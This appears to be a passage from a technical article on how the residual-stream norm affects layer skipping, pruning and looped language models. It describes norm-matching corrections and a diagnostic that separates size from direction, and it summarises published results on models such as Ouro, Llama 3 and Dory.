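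*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes the size of the residual stream as having almost no effect on the forward computation. That is right for the next sublayer, but the proof shows that size matters when layer outputs are added to the stream. Scaling the state by 1.25 at a join weakens the contribution of every layer above it by 20% relative to everything written below. Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, describes a related effect in models that repeat a block, where the block becomes less sensitive to changes in its input as the input gets larger.

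The proof depends on the final normalization. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) multiplied the last state of Ouro-1.4B, a released language model, by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the model's loss hardly changed. In a model of the same size that they trained without the final normalization, raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 increased the loss from 11 to 98. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports that next-token scores grow rapidly during training when the final normalization is removed and nothing replaces it.

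The result depends on where the norms are placed. With norms on both sides of each sublayer, the proof still holds. With an output norm alone, as in OLMo 2, the factor also changes the input to each later MLP. In a double-norm model, the factor weakens only the first update after the join, because the outer normalization then resets the state's length. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a factor at every sublayer of a looped model and sets it to √(2N) for N layer passes, or about 7 for 24 passes.

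### Matching the norm that the next layer received in training

The correction needs the norms from two runs on the same texts. The first is a run of the intact model, which gives the norm that the layer after the join normally receives. The second is a run of the altered model up to the join. For a skip of layer 4, the reference is the state entering layer 5 in the intact model:

```
# ref: state the next layer receives in the intact model
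# x:   state it receives in the altered model
# both: text x position x coordinate, without padding
ratio = ref.float().norm(dim=-1) / x.float().norm(dim=-1)
c_first = ratio[:, 0].median()
c_rest = ratio[:, 1:].median()

# when running the altered model
factor = torch.where(position == 0, c_first, c_rest)
x = x * factor.unsqueeze(-1)
```

Here `position` is the token's place in the text, not its index in the current batch of states, which is usually 0 during generation because each new token arrives alone. If there are several joins, they should be corrected from the bottom of the stack to the top, because each correction changes the norms at the next join. The factors should also be checked on texts that weren't used to compute the medians.

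The first token needs its own factor because of its massive activation. Suppose its extreme value is 1,000 and the factor for ordinary tokens is 1.25. Applying that factor to the first token raises the value to 1,250, but the step-down layers would still subtract only about 1,000, leaving about 250. Rescaling the first token to the norm of an ordinary token is worse. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates of size 1, that would shrink the extreme value to about 64, and the step-down layers would then leave about −936. Between the step-up and the step-down, the first token's norm barely changes from layer to layer, so its correct factor is usually close to 1. Periods and newlines with massive activations need the same treatment.

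If one factor works for all tokens, it can be built into the weights. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the embedding matrix by the factor, along with the output matrices of every attention and MLP sublayer below the removed layer. Because normalization is scale-invariant, those sublayers still compute the same updates, scaled by the factor. Any biases added to the stream must be scaled too. If a model uses one matrix for both the embedding and the final prediction, the two uses have to be separated first, or the factor would also multiply the scores of all tokens.

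### A test that separates size from direction

Norm matching also makes it possible to find out whether a layer fails because its input has the wrong size or the wrong direction. The test combines the two directions with the two norms. If h₃ and h₄ are the states after layers 3 and 4 in the intact model, the four runs for a skip of layer 4 give layer 5 these inputs:

| Run | Input to layer 5 | Direction | Norm |
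|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | h₄ | Trained | Trained |
| Wrong norm only | h₄ scaled to the norm of h₃ | Trained | Altered |
| Wrong direction only | h₃ scaled to the norm of h₄ | Altered | Trained |
| Skip | h₃ | Altered | Altered |

The scaling here uses each token's norm from the intact run, not a median, so no error in size remains. It requires running the intact model as well, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical correction.

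As an invented example, suppose the loss is 3.00 for the intact model, 3.05 with only the norm wrong, 3.40 with only the direction wrong, and 3.50 for the skip, where both are wrong. The wrong norm alone raises the loss by 0.05 and the wrong direction alone raises it by 0.40. The remaining 0.05 arises only when both are wrong. If the norm were the main cause, the run with only the norm wrong would do nearly as badly as the skip, and correcting the skip's norm would nearly restore the original loss.

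The rescaling proof shows that the run with only the wrong norm is equivalent to the intact model with all updates above the join slightly too strong. For a single skipped layer in GPT-2 XL, the updates are only about 4.5% too strong, so the test is more informative for wide gaps.

For a reordering, the state is rescaled before each layer in the altered stretch, and before the first layer above it, to the norm that layer received in training. The matching control keeps the trained order but gives each layer the norm it received in the altered run. As a check on the procedure, reinserting h₄ unchanged must reproduce the intact loss exactly. Another run uses a random direction with the trained norm to measure how much a wholly wrong direction raises the loss.

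### What existing corrections show

No published study appears to have run all four versions on an ordinary language model after layer surgery, though several have run parts of the test. For example, Chen and colleagues ran fixed-norm loops in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the loops still did damage. Most of the other evidence comes from work on removing layers.

*Prune&Comp* attributes much of the damage from removing a layer to the missing growth in magnitude. When its method removed five layers from Llama 3 8B, the average perplexity on three sets of text was 14.6, compared with 28.7 for the uncorrected baseline and 8.5 for the intact model. The corrected version also reassessed which layer to remove next after each removal, while the baseline didn't, so the two may have removed different layers and the gain can't all be credited to the rescaling.

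In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with the same layers removed. One of them, LinearPatch, from *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025), mixes the coordinates with a fixed matrix, scales each mixed coordinate separately, and then undoes the mixing. Their own method fits a full matrix that predicts the state above the gap from the state below it. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on nine common-sense and reading tasks, where guessing would score about 36%.

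| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of 32 layers removed | Llama 3.1 8B, 11 removed | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B, 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 67.8 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| None | 42.6 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Prune&Comp | 47.3 | 43.0 | 45.8 |
| LinearPatch | 53.3 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| Full matrix | 60.0 | 53.9 | 57.8 |

In the first column, magnitude correction recovers less than a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the full matrix recovers about 69%. In the other two columns, magnitude correction makes the result worse. This suggests that magnitude is a minor part of the problem, though the comparison is imperfect. Yun and colleagues describe Prune&Comp as using a factor for each coordinate, but the Prune&Comp paper defines a single factor for the whole state. The uncorrected model also scores higher with 11 layers removed than with seven, so small differences between scores this close to chance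 mean little. The choice of layers can matter more than the correction. When seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B were removed using a different criterion, the model scored 57.1% without correction.

The fitted matrix gives a more specific hint that the missing update turns the state. Yun and colleagues write the matrix as I + M, where I leaves the state unchanged and M estimates the missing update. Any M is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, for which Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx = 0 for every state x, the antisymmetric part adds a vector at a right angle to the state, which turns the state rather than simply stretching it. In both models they examined, this part was about as large as the symmetric one. But the full matrix has nearly 17 million entries in these models, so it also replaces some of the computation that the removed layers did.

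Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, ran a more explicit control to separate the effects of size and direction, but between two models. They translated states from Pythia-160M with a fitted linear map and replaced the states at layer 16 of Pythia-410M with them. The translated vectors had a norm of about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the native ones.

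| State at layer 16 | Correct answers among 396 |
|---|---|
| Native state, reinserted | 35 |
| Translated state | 1 |
| Translated state with the native norm | 3 |
| Random vector with the native norm | 0 |

The two middle rows are averages over three runs. Restoring the norm hardly helped, although the translated states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the native ones. That is an angle of about 13°, so either small errors in direction can greatly harm performance or a few outlier dimensions inflate the similarity. The unaltered model answered only 9% of the questions correctly, so a partial recovery would be hard to measure. States from another model are also likely to differ more from the native states than those from a neighbouring layer do.

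In a related control for attention heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed a known group of heads from GPT-2 small and replayed the intact run's divisors in every LayerNorm. With the original divisors in place, the method for finding the heads that take over had a detection score of 0.983 instead of 0.941, where 1 is perfect. The changed divisors therefore didn't create the signal of self-repair in this case.

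### Removing the normalization between loop passes

The most direct evidence about normalizing a state at a join comes from looped language models, which are trained to run the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They apply the whole stack up to four times, and during training they make a prediction after every pass. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat a block any number of times.

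Ouro applies its final normalization after every pass and sends the normalized state into the next one. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) restricted it to the last pass. The path from the last state to the prediction stayed the same, and with a single pass the two versions are identical. They then asked the models to evaluate Boolean circuits, a task with two equally common answers. Ouro-2.6B scored as follows:

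| Passes | As released | Without normalization between passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.058 |
| 4 (as trained) | 0.642 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.583 | 0.000 |

A score of zero is far below chance, so the altered model no longer gave either of the two permitted answers. At two passes, its predictions had spread over almost the whole vocabulary, and their entropy had risen from 0.8 to 12.5 bits. By 32 passes, it mostly gave one token that wasn't an answer. A linear classifier fitted to its states after four passes did little better (0.556) than one fitted to shuffled labels (0.519), so the answer was no longer readable from the state either.

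Runaway growth can't explain this collapse. The state's norm stayed within a factor of 2.021 of its value after the first pass, and its absolute size stayed in the range of the unaltered models. The final normalization also removes any error in length before the prediction. A factor of two isn't negligible, since by the rescaling proof it would halve later updates in a pre-norm model. But small models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained from scratch coped with more. They had 19 million parameters and ran six layers four times, with 16 random seeds for each version:

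| Task and version | Accuracy at 4 passes (as trained) | Accuracy at 16 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, without normalization between passes | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Circuits, with it | 0.963 | 0.618 |
| Following pointers, without it | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Following pointers, with it | 0.988 | 0.781 |

On the circuit task, the norm grew by a factor of 4.84 across passes without the normalization and 1.45 with it, but the version without it did better. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that as the norm grows, each pass changes the state less, so the loop settles. That would follow from the rescaling proof, but they didn't measure the relative update sizes. They conclude that a model needs to run with the loop it was trained with, whether or not that loop includes a normalization.

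In a second experiment, they removed the normalization from small models that had been trained with it. Median accuracy on circuits fell from 0.998 to 0.639. Retraining only the final normalization and the output matrix raised it to 0.756, recovering a third of the loss, and ten times as much training added almost nothing. When they also retrained the last layer of the repeated block, accuracy returned to 0.996. The final normalization cancels errors in the length of the output state, so the states must have differed in direction or content. It is less clear where the damage began, because the last layer runs in every pass and retraining it changes the loop too. That layer also holds 4.2 of the 19 million parameters, enough to relearn part of the task. Retraining the output raised accuracy from 0.578 to 0.671 even at one pass, where removing the normalization changes nothing and there was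 no damage to repair.

The Ouro result is therefore strong evidence that runaway scale isn't the whole cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of direction. An RMSNorm usually has a learned gain, so removing the norm changes the state's direction as well as its length. Two more runs, which Viakhirev and colleagues don't report, would separate these effects. One would keep the gain but give each state its unnormalized length, and the other would drop the gain but keep the normalized length.

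The finding transfers only partly to models that were never trained to loop. Ouro's first layer was trained on the normalized output of its last layer, so the experiment removed something the trained weights relied on. In an ordinary model, a new join has no trained arrangement to restore, and the direction of the incoming state may be unfamiliar whatever its norm. Inserting a normalization there also departs from training. Viakhirev and colleagues ran the closest test of an insertion by adding a normalization between Huginn's passes. Its scores hardly changed, but the result is uninformative because Huginn already failed all their tasks. Huginn also normalizes its stream after each sublayer, so another normalization may have had little effect. The tasks were synthetic, and even the unaltered Ouro-2.6B scored only 14 points above chance.

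### Loops in which the norm does run away

The state's norm can grow very large when a loop has no normalization between passes. Sharma and Vu trained looped pre-norm models with 44 and 129 million parameters to make a prediction after each of four passes. With normalization before every prediction, the final norms averaged 39,207 and 56,051, respectively. The norms were 44 and 77 when the models predicted directly from the unnormalized state, and 17 and 22 when the models kept the normalization before each prediction but were trained with a small penalty on the norm.

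This happens because the normalization removes the state's length before the loss is computed. Making a state longer doesn't change the prediction at that pass, so training receives almost no signal against it, and the residual stream carries the extra length into the next pass. Later losses depend on that length indirectly, but the signal from them weakens as the norm grows.

This growth made the additional passes useless, though it didn't make the models collapse. In the larger model with normalized predictions, perplexity was 4.98 after one pass and 4.97 after four. With the penalty, it fell from 4.67 to 4.53. An update barely changes the direction of such a long state, as the rescaling proof predicts. Sharma and Vu also ran a version of the wrong-norm control, resetting each token's norm to its value after the first pass. This cut the final norms to between 40% and 55% of their usual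 values but raised the loss by at most 0.0055. A twofold error in norm was thus almost harmless in these models, but they had been trained to loop, and their layers may have adapted to a wide range of norms.

Growth can also prevent a model from training in the first place. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, compared looped models on a task that requires tracking a changing state over a long sequence. The pre-norm version diverged at larger depths, which they attribute to the unbounded growth of its activations. The post-norm version stayed bounded but gained little from additional depth. Their remedy keeps pre-norm and shrinks the old stream at each addition:

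x ← αx + β · f(Norm(x))

with α below 1. If no update is longer than B, the stream can't keep growing beyond βB/(1 − α), which is B for α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. They also mix the original input back in between passes. They measured the growth in untrained models, so it shows that a deep pre-norm loop can be hard to train, not that a few extra passes through a trained block will diverge.

Some developers avoid the problem by normalizing the state between passes from the start of loop training. NVIDIA's Dory1.0-4B, which Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dory1.0-4B*, repeats the middle 40 of its 72 layers. Before each pass, it adds the output x of the first 16 layers to the current state s and normalizes the sum, and it normalizes the result again afterwards:

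s ← N(F(N(s + x)))

F is the repeated block, and N sets each token's L2 norm to one, without a learned gain. The model was trained with one to four passes through F, and its scores stay nearly level from four passes to eight. On GSM8K, for example, it scores 86.4% with one pass, 89.8% with four and 90.0% with eight. Fishman and colleagues didn't test the normalization separately, and the underlying architecture already normalizes the residual stream after every sublayer.
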